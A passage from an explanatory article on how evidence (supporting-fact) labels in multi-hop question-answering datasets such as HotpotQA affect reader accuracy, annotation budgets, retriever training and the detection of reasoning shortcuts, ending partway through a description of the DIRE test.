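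Answers seem to help a model find evidence more than the reverse. When Thayaparan and colleagues retrained the HotpotQA model on supporting facts alone, its supporting-fact F1 fell from 65.28 to 46.44. That drop of 19 points is much larger than the two-point gain in answer F1, though the two scores measure different things. Tu and colleagues suggest a reason. The sentence that contains the answer is always evidence, so knowing the answer identifies one supporting fact. Finding a supporting fact doesn't always locate the answer, because a question has several and the one the model predicts with the most confidence may not contain it.

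### Whether stronger readers still gain

The HotpotQA model learned to read almost entirely from the dataset. Later readers start from language models pretrained on large amounts of text, so they may already have learned much of what the labels could teach them. Most papers on these readers don't show how much the labels contribute, because every version they test uses them. Two papers also test a version without the labels.

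Alkhaldi and colleagues used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, in two separate models, one to find supporting facts and one to answer. They compared several ways of passing the predicted facts to the reader:

| What the reader does with the supporting facts | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the predicted facts | 76.96 |
| Reads only the predicted facts | 74.51 |
| Reads everything, with the predicted facts marked | 74.93 |
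| The same, with both models trained together | 77.73 |
| Reads everything, with the gold facts marked | 79.36 |

Predicted facts made the reader worse unless it was trained together with the model that predicted them. Alkhaldi and colleagues think the separately trained reader relied too heavily on predictions that were sometimes wrong. In joint training, the predictions keep changing and the reader is penalized more for following wrong ones, so it learns to rely on them less. The relative weight of the two losses made little difference, as F1 varied by less than a point when the weight on the evidence loss ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

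Using the facts adds 0.77 points over ignoring them, but this understates what the labels contribute, because the baseline also depends on them. Every version chooses which two paragraphs to read using a relevance score from the evidence model, which learned it from the labels. In a fuller version that also marks the entity linking the two paragraphs, removing that score lowered F1 from 78.46 to 76.88.

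In *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of T5, a pretrained model that writes its output piece by piece. The baseline learned to write only the answer. The other version learned to write the title of the first gold paragraph and the numbers of its supporting sentences, then the same for the second paragraph, and then the answer. This order means the model can use the evidence when it writes the answer. Answer F1 rose from 77.8 to 78.9 on HotpotQA and from 69.1 to 70.5 on IIRC, another multi-hop dataset.

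| Reader | F1 without the labels | F1 with the labels | Gain | Share of the missing F1 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* (2018) | 56.19 | 58.28 | 2.09 | 4.8% |
| Alkhaldi and colleagues | 76.96 | 77.73 | 0.77 | 3.3% |
| Yavuz and colleagues | 77.8 | 78.9 | 1.1 | 5.0% |

The stronger readers gained at most about half as many points as the original model, but the three gains are similar as a share of the points each model needed for a perfect score. Ho and colleagues also found in 2023 that predicting evidence can improve answers. The labels therefore seem to keep helping a little as readers improve.

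Gains this small are uncertain. *Bactrainus* reports a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8 points for the difference between two readers on the same development questions. Two versions of one reader agree more often, so their interval would be narrower, but it would still not account for variation between training runs. A gain of 0.77 points in one run is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger taken together, because accuracy rose in all three HotpotQA comparisons and on IIRC.

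A better pretrained model improves answer accuracy much more. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes a system that uses the labels throughout. When ALBERT-xxlarge, a much larger model, replaced the smallest version of BERT and the rest of the system stayed the same, answer F1 rose from 74.76 to 83.46.

There is also less room now for better selection to improve accuracy. The system in *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* scored 69.23 F1 with its own selected paragraphs, 69.15 with the gold paragraphs and 71.67 with the gold sentences. The paper takes this as a sign that the model is less sensitive to irrelevant paragraphs than the HotpotQA baseline. However, a selector trained on the labels had removed most of those paragraphs before they reached the reader. The result is better evidence that selecting paragraphs is fairly easy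 than that the reader handles irrelevant ones well.

Large language models that have had no training on the task still suffer badly from distraction. In *Bactrainus*, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered HotpotQA questions from prompts alone:

| Text supplied | F1, 8 billion parameters | F1, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.76 | 41.85 |
| Gold sentences | 74.52 | 80.04 |
| Gold paragraphs | 72.44 | 79.23 |
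| Gold paragraphs and the two most similar distractors | 65.53 | 70.96 |
| All paragraphs | 57.20 | 58.61 |

The larger model lost 21 points and the smaller one lost 17 when they were given all the paragraphs instead of the gold sentences, which almost eliminated the larger model's advantage.

Training on the task changes this. A single 8-billion-parameter model trained to produce both evidence and answers scored 83.31, while a separate selector and reader of the same size scored 85.41. The reader reached 86.46 when given the gold sentences, so perfect selection would have added only about a point. The earlier *Longformer* (2020) also gained about 4.2 points of joint F1 by choosing paragraphs in a separate first stage.

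None of these results show how much the labels themselves add to a modern language model's accuracy. Measuring that would require a model fine-tuned on answers alone and given all ten paragraphs, which *Bactrainus* does not include. Its results suggest, however, that the labels are now more useful for training a selector than the reader.

### Labels or more questions

A gain of one or two points may not justify the cost of the labels if the same money would have bought more questions. Dua, Singh and Gardner (2020) tested this in *Benefits of Intermediate Annotations in Reading Comprehension*, using two datasets. DROP has questions that require counting or arithmetic, and Quoref has questions that require working out which person or thing a word refers to. Each question in both datasets comes with a single passage, so the study involved neither a search nor distractor paragraphs.

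One DROP question asks how many touchdown passes the quarterback Jay Cutler threw in the second half of a football game. The answer is 3, and a model is meant to get it by finding the passes and counting them. But the passage also mentions a "3-yard" pass, so a model could copy the 3 from there, or get 3 by subtracting two unrelated numbers. A model trained only on answers gets the same reward for each method.

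Dua and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers read a question, its answer and the passage, then highlight the essential parts of the passage. For DROP, workers marked the full description of each relevant event. For Quoref, they marked the chain of expressions that refer to the person or thing in the answer. Workers earned $1 for a batch of ten questions, which took about five minutes. The labels cost $850 for 8,500 in DROP and $200 for 2,000 in Quoref, or 10 cents each. Dua and colleagues put the price of a new question with its answer at 40 cents for DROP and 70 cents for Quoref.

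The models were based on BERT for DROP and on XLNet, another pretrained model, for Quoref. Dua and colleagues added two terms to the usual answer loss:

$$L_1 = \alpha_1\, \text{CE}(g, \sigma(p)), \qquad L_2 = \alpha_2 \sum_{\ell} \sigma(p_\ell)$$

The model computes a score $p_\ell$ for each word $\ell$, and the function $\sigma$ turns this score into a probability that the word belongs to the evidence. The cross-entropy CE, the same kind of penalty as $L_{\text{sup}}$ above, compares these probabilities with the workers' highlights $g$. The second term grows with every word the model marks, which discourages it from marking the whole passage. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ scale the two terms relative to the answer loss.

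Dua and colleagues then fixed a total budget and varied the share they spent on labels. On DROP, a budget of $7,000 with 2% spent on labels gave an F1 1.7 points higher than $10,000 spent entirely on questions. At their prices, these budgets buy the following:

| Budget | Questions with answers | Evidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000, 2% on labels | 17,150 | 1,400 |
| $10,000, none on labels | 25,000 | 0 |

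The 1,400 labels, which cost $140, more than made up for the loss of 7,850 questions. Spending just 1% of the budget on labels improved the results. Performance was best at about 2%, enough to label roughly a tenth of the questions, and fell when the share was larger.

Dua and colleagues attribute the decline to having fewer questions, because some of the budget went to labels. That probably isn't the whole explanation. The most they spent on labels for DROP was 7% of a $7,000 budget, which would have bought only 1,225 of the 17,500 questions the full budget would cover. The additional loss terms may also have begun to compete with the answer loss, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

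Evidence from other tasks also supports labelling only part of a dataset. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) studies models that must base their predictions on a few selected sentences, which usually makes them less accurate. On three of five datasets, such a model trained with evidence labels on 25% of the training data matched one that read the full text. For two of those three, the paper reports that labelling more than 25% seemed to bring diminishing returns.

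HotpotQA has labels for every question, and its makers did not test how much of the two-point gain they would have got from labeling only a tenth of the questions. A rough calculation still suggests that the labels were good value. Labeling the 90,564 training questions at 10 cents each would cost about $9,000. The 18,089 easy questions, which raised F1 by half as much, would cost between $7,000 and $13,000 at the prices for DROP and Quoref. The comparison somewhat favors the labels, because most of the easy questions need only one paragraph and the test questions are hard.

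HotpotQA's labels probably cost less than 10 cents, too, because the workers who wrote the questions also marked the evidence, so nobody had to read the paragraphs a second time. R4C's detailed derivations cost 90 cents a question, more than twice the price of a new DROP question. The results of Dua and colleagues don't imply that labels at that price would improve accuracy more than additional questions would. Pseudo-labels, which a model produces, could reduce the cost further.

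### A test on biased training data

Dua and colleagues also tested whether the labels make a model less dependent on accidental patterns. In DROP, 18% of the training questions have the answer 1, 2 or 3, partly because about 40% of the passages describe American football games. A model can therefore do fairly well by guessing a small number. In Quoref, about 65% of the answers are names that appear in the first sentence of the passage. These biases in what the answer tends to be, or where it tends to appear, are simpler than the shortcut in the bonobo question.

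For DROP, the team sampled 10,000 training questions with answers from 0 to 9, which kept the bias towards low numbers. They tested the model on a set where each of the ten answers was equally common. For Quoref, they used 5,000 biased training questions and a test set with as many answers from the first sentence as from the rest of the passage. They then spent another $250 on DROP and $100 on Quoref, buying either more questions with the same bias or evidence labels. On DROP, $250 buys 625 questions or 2,500 labels.

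| Training data | DROP F1 | DROP confusion loss | Quoref F1 | Quoref confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased questions only | 24.6 | 101.5 | 61.8 | 103.0 |
| More biased questions added | 25.5 | 107.5 | 62.7 | 109.0 |
| Evidence labels added | 28.1 | 94.5 | 64.3 | 97.0 |

The labels raised F1 by 3.5 points on DROP and 2.5 on Quoref, while the extra questions raised it by 0.9 on each. The test sets don't share the training sets' bias, so a model can't achieve these gains by favouring the common answers.

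Confusion loss measures whether a model's errors pile up on a few answers. Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of questions with correct answer $i$ to which the model gave answer $j$. Setting the diagonal to zero removes the correct predictions and leaves a matrix of errors, $\tilde{C}$. The confusion loss is the largest singular value of this matrix, which is the most it can stretch a vector $x$ of length 1:

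$$\|\tilde{C}\| = \max_{\|x\|=1} \|\tilde{C}x\|$$

Suppose there are three possible answers and a model makes six errors. The errors could be spread evenly, or the model could give the third answer every time:

$$\tilde{C}_{\text{even}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{C}_{\text{piled}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&3\\0&0&3\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The confusion loss is 2 for the evenly spread errors and $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$ for the concentrated ones. In the experiment, the best possible values, with errors spread perfectly evenly, were 90.1 for DROP and 87.0 for Quoref.

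Adding biased questions increased confusion loss on both datasets even though F1 rose, so the remaining errors must have become more concentrated. Adding labels reduced confusion loss, but part of that reduction is due to the model making fewer errors, since the matrix contains counts. If the distance from a perfect F1 is used as a rough measure of error, errors on DROP fell by 4.6% and confusion loss by 6.9%, which suggests that the errors also became more evenly spread. On Quoref, errors fell by 6.5% and confusion loss by only 5.8%, so there is little sign that the pattern of errors changed.

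The false-positive rates on DROP, which reflect how often the model gives an answer when that answer is wrong, provide more direct evidence. With the labels, the rate for the three most common answers fell from 47.7% to 39.6%, and the rate for the other seven rose from 30.4% to 36.3%. The model still made many mistakes, but fewer of them came from defaulting to the numbers it had seen most often in training.

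## Using the labels to train the search for documents

Yang and colleagues trained HotpotQA's original model in the distractor setting, then also tested it in the full-wiki setting, where a search picked its ten paragraphs. All of its scores on the development questions fell:

| | Ten given paragraphs | Ten paragraphs from a search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 58.28 | 34.36 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | 66.66 | 40.98 |
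| Joint F1 | 40.86 | 17.73 |
| Answer F1, bridge questions | 59.09 | 30.42 |
| Answer F1, comparison questions | 55.05 | 50.70 |

The search collected up to 5,000 paragraphs that shared words and word pairs with the question, then ranked them with a score that gives rare words more weight. This works for most comparison questions, such as the one about Iron Maiden and AC/DC, because they name both subjects. But the Radiohead question does not name Thom Yorke, so it shares few words with his article.

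Across all development questions, the top ten results included 56% of the gold paragraphs. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same search returned both gold paragraphs for only 28.21% of the questions. Their figures imply that it returned at least one for about 83%, so for most questions the search found only one of the two articles.

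### Finding the evidence and using it

Even when the model was given just the two gold paragraphs, so it didn't need to search, it reached only 63.58 F1, well below the 91 of human workers. Adding the distractors lowered its score by about 5 points, and relying on the search lowered it by 24 more.

Questions that a model can answer easily can still be hard to find documents for. On samples of 1,000 questions, the gold paragraphs had an average rank of 288 for training questions that a model had answered with confidence, and 304 for the harder development questions.

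A different search method doesn't necessarily help if the reader can't use the passages it retrieves. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) counts extraction failures, in which a system has the gold passage for a step but fails to get the fact from it. The study compared BM25, a standard word-matching formula, with Contriever, which compares meanings. On 2,417 MuSiQue questions, BM25 had 598 extraction failures and Contriever had 725, while overall accuracy stayed at about 51–52%.

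When both searches had found the gold passage, 77% of BM25's extraction failures also occurred with Contriever. The paper attributes these failures to the corpus. But the experiment changed only the search, so it can't rule out that the component reading the passages caused them.

### GoldEn Retriever

Qi and colleagues addressed the missing second article with GoldEn Retriever (short for "Gold Entity"), which searches twice. One HotpotQA question asks which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg will adapt as a film. The question doesn't name the author, Ernest Cline. The system works as follows:

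1. A query generator selects a phrase from the question that identifies *Armada*, and an ordinary search engine returns five paragraphs.
2. A second generator reads the question and these paragraphs and selects the phrase "Ernest Cline". The engine returns five more paragraphs.
3. A reader similar to HotpotQA's original model answers from all ten.

Both generators are versions of DrQA's reader that output a query instead of an answer. HotpotQA doesn't include the right queries, so Qi and colleagues derived them from the gold paragraphs. For each step, they found the longest stretches of text that the next gold paragraph shared with the question or the text already retrieved. They then ran these candidates through the search engine and kept the one best at finding the gold paragraph.

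The following scores all come from the same reader with ten paragraphs:

| Search | Both gold paragraphs found | Supporting-fact F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's search | 28.21% | 46.78 | 36.34 |
| One search with a newer engine | 36.91% | 54.82 | 38.19 |
| GoldEn Retriever | 61.01% | 64.58 | 49.79 |
| GoldEn Retriever with the derived queries | | 77.00 | 62.32 |

GoldEn Retriever raised answer F1 by 11.6 points over a single search with the same engine. It found both gold paragraphs for 53.23% of non-comparison questions, up from 27.88%.

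The last row of the table uses the gold paragraphs at test time, so its score is an upper bound. Replacing only the first generated query with the derived one raised answer F1 to 52.53, and replacing the second as well added almost 10 points. The second query is harder to generate because it must be selected from much more text. For example, to find the population of the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North, the generator produced the query "Yau Tsim Mong District of Hong Kong" instead of "Hong Kong".

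These results don't isolate the value of the labels, because GoldEn Retriever learns from gold paragraphs what to search for and also searches twice instead of once. A second search with untrained queries might have produced part of the gain.

### Training a retriever on gold passages

Most later systems train the retriever itself. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, and scores each passage by how well its numbers match the question's. The network can process millions of passages in advance, so searches are fast. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) introduced DPR, an influential retriever of this kind.

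Training requires a positive example $p^+$, which is a passage the retriever should find, and several negative examples $p^-$, which it should not. If $s(q,p)$ is the score of passage $p$ for question $q$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_{p^-} e^{s(q,p^-)}}$$

If the gold passage scores 2 and two negatives score 3 and 1, the loss is 1.41. If training raises the gold passage's score to 4 and the other scores stay the same, the loss falls to 0.35.

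Gold labels supply the positive passages, and negatives are easy to find. As negatives, DPR uses the positive passages of other questions in the same training batch, plus one "hard" negative that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches for which annotators marked a short answer and a passage that contains it. On this dataset, adding hard negatives raised the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 passages from 73.0% to 78.0%.

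For multi-hop questions, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, built the second query by adding the first retrieved passage to the question. Their system, MDR, scores a pair of passages as

$$P(p_1,p_2 \mid q) = P(p_1 \mid q)\; P(p_2 \mid q, p_1)$$

In training, the first gold passage is the positive example for the question alone, and the second is the positive example for the question combined with the first passage. For the Radiohead question, the retriever learns to find the article on Thom Yorke from the question plus the text about Radiohead, which names him.

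HotpotQA's labels identify the two gold paragraphs but not their order. Xiong and colleagues treated the one containing the answer as the second. This turned out to be essential:

| Retriever | HotpotQA questions with both gold passages ranked first |
|---|---|
| Word matching | 10.3% |
| Dense, one search | 25.2% |
| MDR trained without the order | 17.6% |
| MDR | 65.9% |

MDR almost solved comparison questions. For bridge questions, Xiong and colleagues inspected 50 errors that remained after a second model re-ranked the results. In half of them, the system had found a different but valid pair of passages, so scores based on the gold labels underestimate the retriever.

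Training MDR and GoldEn Retriever requires labels only for the gold paragraphs, not for the sentences within them. HotpotQA chose each pair of paragraphs before anyone wrote the question, so the gold paragraphs were known before workers marked any supporting facts. Success in training retrievers is therefore not a reason to pay people to mark sentences.

### Gold labels against cheaper signals

Distant supervision, which DrQA used to train its reader, can also supply positive examples for training a retriever. When the highest-ranked BM25 passage containing the answer replaced each gold passage in DPR's Natural Questions training data, retrieval accuracy fell by only one point, much less than when DPR was trained without hard negatives.

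However, their measure favours the cheaper method because it counts a search as successful if a retrieved passage contains the answer, even if the passage doesn't support it.

*Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* (Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues, 2021) measured how training the retriever with human evidence labels affects answers. REALM trains its retriever and reader together and treats passages containing the answer as positives. The improved version, REALM++, adds a loss term that rewards the retriever for giving a high probability to the passages that annotators marked as evidence in Natural Questions.

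REALM++ gained 5.4 points of exact match over their own run of REALM, but only 0.4 of them came from the labels:

| Version | Exact match, Natural Questions test set |
|---|---|
| REALM | 39.4 |
| With exact search, larger batches and more passages in training | 42.8 |
| With gold passages as well | 43.2 |
| Reading 100 passages instead of 10 at test time | 44.8 |

The labels helped slightly more, by 1.3 points on the development set, when the retriever stayed fixed and another model re-ranked its results.

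A retriever can also create its own training data. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2021), in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT*, did this with ColBERT, which stores a list of numbers for each word of a passage instead of one list for the whole passage. Their system, ColBERT-QA, starts with BM25 results for each training question. The highest-ranked passages that contain the answer become positive examples, and passages without it become negative ones. ColBERT trains on these examples, searches the collection itself, and trains again on the better examples it finds. To keep it from reinforcing its own choices, they never used a model to pick examples for questions it had trained on.

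On Natural Questions, ColBERT-QA found the answer in its top 20 passages for 82.9% of questions after one round of training, 85.0% after two and 85.3% after three. DPR, which was trained with gold passages, scored 78.4%. Most of ColBERT-QA's lead comes from its more detailed representation of text, since a version with one list of numbers per passage scored 78.3%. That version roughly matched DPR without gold labels, although the two also differed in their search procedure and in the negative passages used for training. The third round improved retrieval slightly but lowered exact match on the development set from 48.6 to 47.9. Khattab and colleagues suggest that a stronger retriever may also find more passages that mislead the reader model.

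Multi-hop questions are a harder test for labels inferred from the answer, since the answer appears in only part of the evidence. Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation*, trained a retriever called DistDR on HotpotQA's bridge questions without using the evidence labels. In each round, DistDR searched for pairs of passages. It kept a pair as a positive example if the pair contained the answer and a reader model could extract it. It then trained on these pairs and searched again.

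DistDR found both gold passages about as often as comparable retrievers with gold labels. The table puts this result beside the same paper's comparisons on Natural Questions, which include ANCE, a DPR-like retriever that keeps updating its negatives:

| Retriever | Measure | Without gold passages | With gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Answer in the top 20, Natural Questions | 78.2 | 78.4 |
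| ANCE | Answer in the top 20, Natural Questions | 79.1 | 81.9 |
| DistDR and BeamDR | Both gold passages in the top ten pairs, HotpotQA | 75.1 | 73.6 |

With gold labels, MDR reached 75.3 on the same HotpotQA questions. Gold labels did help the readers. With DPR, exact match on Natural Questions was 37.9 without gold passages and 41.5 with them. On HotpotQA, BeamDR, the closest match to DistDR in design and settings, scored only one point higher than DistDR in exact match.

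DistDR needed a good initial retriever, and used one trained on Natural Questions. A retriever that Zhao and colleagues trained on pairs found by word matching retrieved both gold passages for only 22.3% of questions. DistDR also can't use yes/no questions, because a passage containing the word "yes" isn't necessarily evidence for the answer.

In the last round of training, 65% of DistDR's training evidence matched the gold labels. Zhao and colleagues examined 50 examples that didn't match. In 38% of these, one passage was enough to answer the question, and in another 28% the pair of passages was a valid alternative to the gold pair. The other 34% were wrong. For example, when the question was which New York county has the sister school of a Zimbabwean school, DistDR found an unrelated school in the correct county. If the sample is representative, about 12% of the training evidence was wrong.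 The wrong evidence hardly affected answer accuracy, but it would be no use to someone checking an answer.

Ferguson, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Data Augmentation Informed by Downstream Question Answering Performance*, used the reader to find additional positives. They first trained a reader on the gold evidence, then searched for other text $c$ that made the correct answer $a$ most likely:

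$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} P(a \mid q, c)$$

This approach works even when the answer is a number that the reader has to calculate. In a check of 100 questions from each dataset, it found relevant text for 91% of questions in IIRC and 84% in QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. BM25 found relevant text for 38% and 41%.

| Retriever's training evidence | IIRC, answer F1 | QASC, accuracy |
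|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 51.1 | 71.8 |
| Gold labels and text found with BM25 | 49.2 | 69.3 |
| Gold labels and text found with the reader | 51.6 | 73.9 |

QASC gained more than IIRC, probably because 70% of its questions have several relevant sets of facts, while many IIRC questions have only one. The method supplements gold labels but still needs them, because the reader that judges the text was trained on them. It can also inherit the reader's shortcuts. For a question about which of two plays came out first, it selected the date of the correct play but no date for the other. Ferguson and colleagues recommend that dataset makers label evidence for a small set of questions and spend the rest of the budget on questions and answers.

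### Recent retrievers

Finding HotpotQA's evidence is no longer difficult for the best systems. *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026) reports that its method placed all the supporting passages in the top ten for 96.20% of questions, compared with 93.30% for earlier methods. Such figures depend on how many passages are searched, and many recent studies search far fewer than the five million in the full-wiki setting.

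Longer chains of passages remain difficult, partly because of how retrievers learn from gold labels. MDR trains on queries that contain only correct earlier passages, but in use its queries contain whatever it has retrieved. GoldEn Retriever has the same mismatch, because when a search missed the gold paragraph during training, Qi and colleagues inserted it.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, used MuSiQue to measure how incorrect earlier passages affect retrieval. A retriever trained in the usual way found a missing gold passage 67% of the time when all the earlier passages were correct. On 1,358 queries that contained incorrect passages, it succeeded 20.8% of the time, and deleting those passages raised this to 32.1%. The rest of the gap arose because these queries were harder to begin with.

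To fix this, Qiu and colleagues have the retriever search for evidence itself at the start of each pass through the training data. They leave any wrong passages it finds in the query and train it to find the earliest gold passage that is still missing. This raised the share of questions with all the gold passages in the top five from 44.6% to 50.5%, using the same network, number of training examples and labels.

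In another comparison, they trained the network to find gold passages from the question alone. The share was 18.9%, the same as before any training. As with MDR, the gold passages were useful only when training also taught the retriever to search in steps.

The better evidence also improved answers. A fixed language model scored 44.1 exact match on MuSiQue with the top five passages from this retriever, and 35.5 with passages found by Search-R1, a much larger search agent trained by reinforcement learning. This compares whole systems, so the 8.6-point difference can't be credited to the new training method alone.

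Another recent approach searches for evidence after a system has proposed an answer. *Retrieving Support to Rank Answers in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Zhang, Moschitti and Vu, 2025) gives the example of a question about when season 6 of *The Next Step* starts. A candidate answer says that "the series" will return in 2018. Checking it requires knowing that *The Next Step* is a series, but an ordinary search favours passages that repeat words such as "season" and "premiere".

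Zhang and colleagues trained a retriever on questions, answers and passages that support those answers. On FocusQA, a dataset for choosing the sentence that answers a question, this retriever ranked a supporting passage in the top 200 for 71.6% of questions, compared with 12.0% for DPR. The share of correctly chosen answers was 28.7% without any support, 22.2% with DPR's passages and 33.1% with the new retriever's. Related text that doesn't support the answer can therefore be worse than no text. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the retrieved support improves the answers of large language models.

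### Whether the training carries over to other collections

Retrievers trained on HotpotQA carry over to other datasets to some extent. Qiu and colleagues tested the published version of MDR, which was trained on HotpotQA, on MuSiQue. It placed all the gold passages in the top five for 31.9% of questions, compared with 18.9% for a newer network without any multi-hop training and 44.6% for one trained in the usual way on just 1,800 MuSiQue questions. MDR's rate was 54.6% on two-hop questions but only 11.1% on three-hop questions.

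The pattern was similar on HotpotQA-Long, a set of questions with three to five hops that Qiu and colleagues built from Wikipedia. MDR found 51.0% of the gold passages in its top five, more than any other system they tested, but retrieved the complete chain within ten passages for only 14.7% of questions. Their own retriever, trained on MuSiQue, did so for 29.6%. MDR stops after two searches, so some of these failures come from its design rather than its training on HotpotQA. *GRITHopper* (2025) instead trains one retriever on a large collection of multi-hop datasets.

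These tests all use Wikipedia, so they are weak evidence about legal or medical documents. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares human labels with pseudo-labels that a language model assigned to passages based on their usefulness. Retrievers trained on the human labels did better than those trained on the pseudo-labels when tested on the kind of data they had trained on, but worse on other data. Training on both kinds of labels in stages matched the results of full human annotation with only 20% of the human labels.

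## Using the labels to detect and reduce reasoning shortcuts

A system can find both gold paragraphs and answer correctly without connecting one to the other. In 2019, two groups built models that cannot make this connection and measured how well they performed on HotpotQA.

### Answering without linking the facts

Min and colleagues trained BERT to read each paragraph separately, with no information passing between paragraphs. For each of the ten paragraphs, the model proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains none. The system outputs the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It reached an answer F1 of 67.08 in the distractor setting, at a time when the best system on HotpotQA's leaderboard scored 69.76. The model still scored 52.13 when the researchers cut every question to five words, starting from the question word.

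People can also answer many bridge questions when one of the two gold paragraphs is missing. On 200 of these questions, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a second group scored 82.06 without one of the gold paragraphs.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what it takes to answer them. They set aside 4% because the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous.

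| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both gold paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government post of the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* |
| One paragraph, because some clues are redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
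| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison |

The questions with weak distractors resemble the bonobo question. In one of them, only one of the ten paragraphs describes an actress with a government post, so a reader can ignore the film. Wikipedia as a whole describes many such actresses, so these questions may need both hops in the full-wiki setting. The questions with redundant clues need only one paragraph, however many distractors there are.

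A test with more text supports the same conclusion. When the model read 500 retrieved paragraphs together with the two gold ones, its F1 fell from 67.08 to 53.12. The extra distractors blocked some shortcuts, but the model still did fairly well without ever comparing paragraphs.

Harder distractors were much less effective at blocking reasoning shortcuts once the model had trained on them. For each question, Min and colleagues took 50 search results and used as distractors the eight paragraphs that their model was most likely to answer from. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, then rose to 60.10 when they retrained it on distractors chosen the same way.

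In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scores each sentence without seeing the others and has to pick one that contains the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader should first learn that the company is The Oberoi Group, but the sentence that places its head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can pick it without identifying the company first. The 57.2% somewhat overstates how well the model could answer the questions, since picking the right sentence is easier than giving the answer.

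Chen and Durrett also made a multiple-choice version with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68.01% of the time, and a model that also read the paragraphs scored 70.01% in a similar test. The nine wrong options were random entities from the paragraphs, so a model can often rule most of them out by knowing what kind of answer the question asks for.

### Adversarial documents

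These experiments prove that shortcuts exist, but not that ordinary models take them. To find out, Jiang and Bansal added paragraphs in which the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. They had found shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. In one of their examples, the singer Sachin Warrier used to work for Tata Consultancy Services, and the task is to name the city where that company has its headquarters. The answer is Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer by looking for that word. Jiang and Bansal block the shortcut in three steps:

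1. They copy the gold paragraph that contains the answer and replace "Mumbai" with a similar word, "Delhi".
2. They replace the company's name with an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit", so the copy no longer concerns Warrier's employer.
3. They add a genuine paragraph containing the new title, so a model can't recognise the fake paragraph by a title that appears nowhere else.

The new paragraphs replace distractors, and Mumbai remains the only correct answer. In a manual check of 50 examples, no fake paragraph contradicted the original answer.

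Jiang and Bansal tested two models with and without supporting-fact training. One was the HotpotQA baseline. The other, a two-hop model, can attend to different parts of the question at each step, and also learns to predict the bridge entity. The table gives exact match on answers:

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, fake paragraphs | Adversarial training, ordinary test | Adversarial training, fake paragraphs |
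|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline with supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop with supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

With ordinary training, the fake paragraphs lowered the baseline's score by 15.7 points without the labels and 9.1 points with them. This would be expected if the labels push a model towards the first hop, and it agrees with the bias test of Dua and colleagues. But the two-hop model lost 13.0 points without the labels and 14.1 with them. It already had some of the same information, because Jiang and Bansal derived the bridge entities from the titles of the gold paragraphs. They suggest another explanation, that the model without the extra task could specialise in predicting answers.

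The labels helped both models when the training data also contained fake paragraphs. The models trained with labels lost less than half a point on the adversarial test, while those trained without them lost 4 to 5 points. Since the same procedure produced the fake paragraphs for training and testing, the models may have learned partly to recognise paragraphs made that way. When Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of fake paragraphs, the models trained with labels scored 43.42 and 44.28, still well ahead of those trained without them.

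### Disconnected reasoning and how to measure it

In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) used the labels to estimate how much of any model's score could come from a shortcut they call disconnected reasoning. A model takes this shortcut when it processes parts of the text separately, none of them containing all the supporting facts, and combines the results to reach the correct output.

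Their example question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model should find that the Cold War started in 1947 and then look for a country that became independent that year. But if India is the only country in the text with a date of independence, a model can choose it without finding when the Cold War started.

To test for this, they split the evidence. Let $C$ be the ten paragraphs, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the two gold ones. The model answers question $Q$ twice, each time without one of the gold paragraphs:

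$$(Q,\; C \setminus \{f_1\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (Q,\; C \setminus \{f_2\})$$

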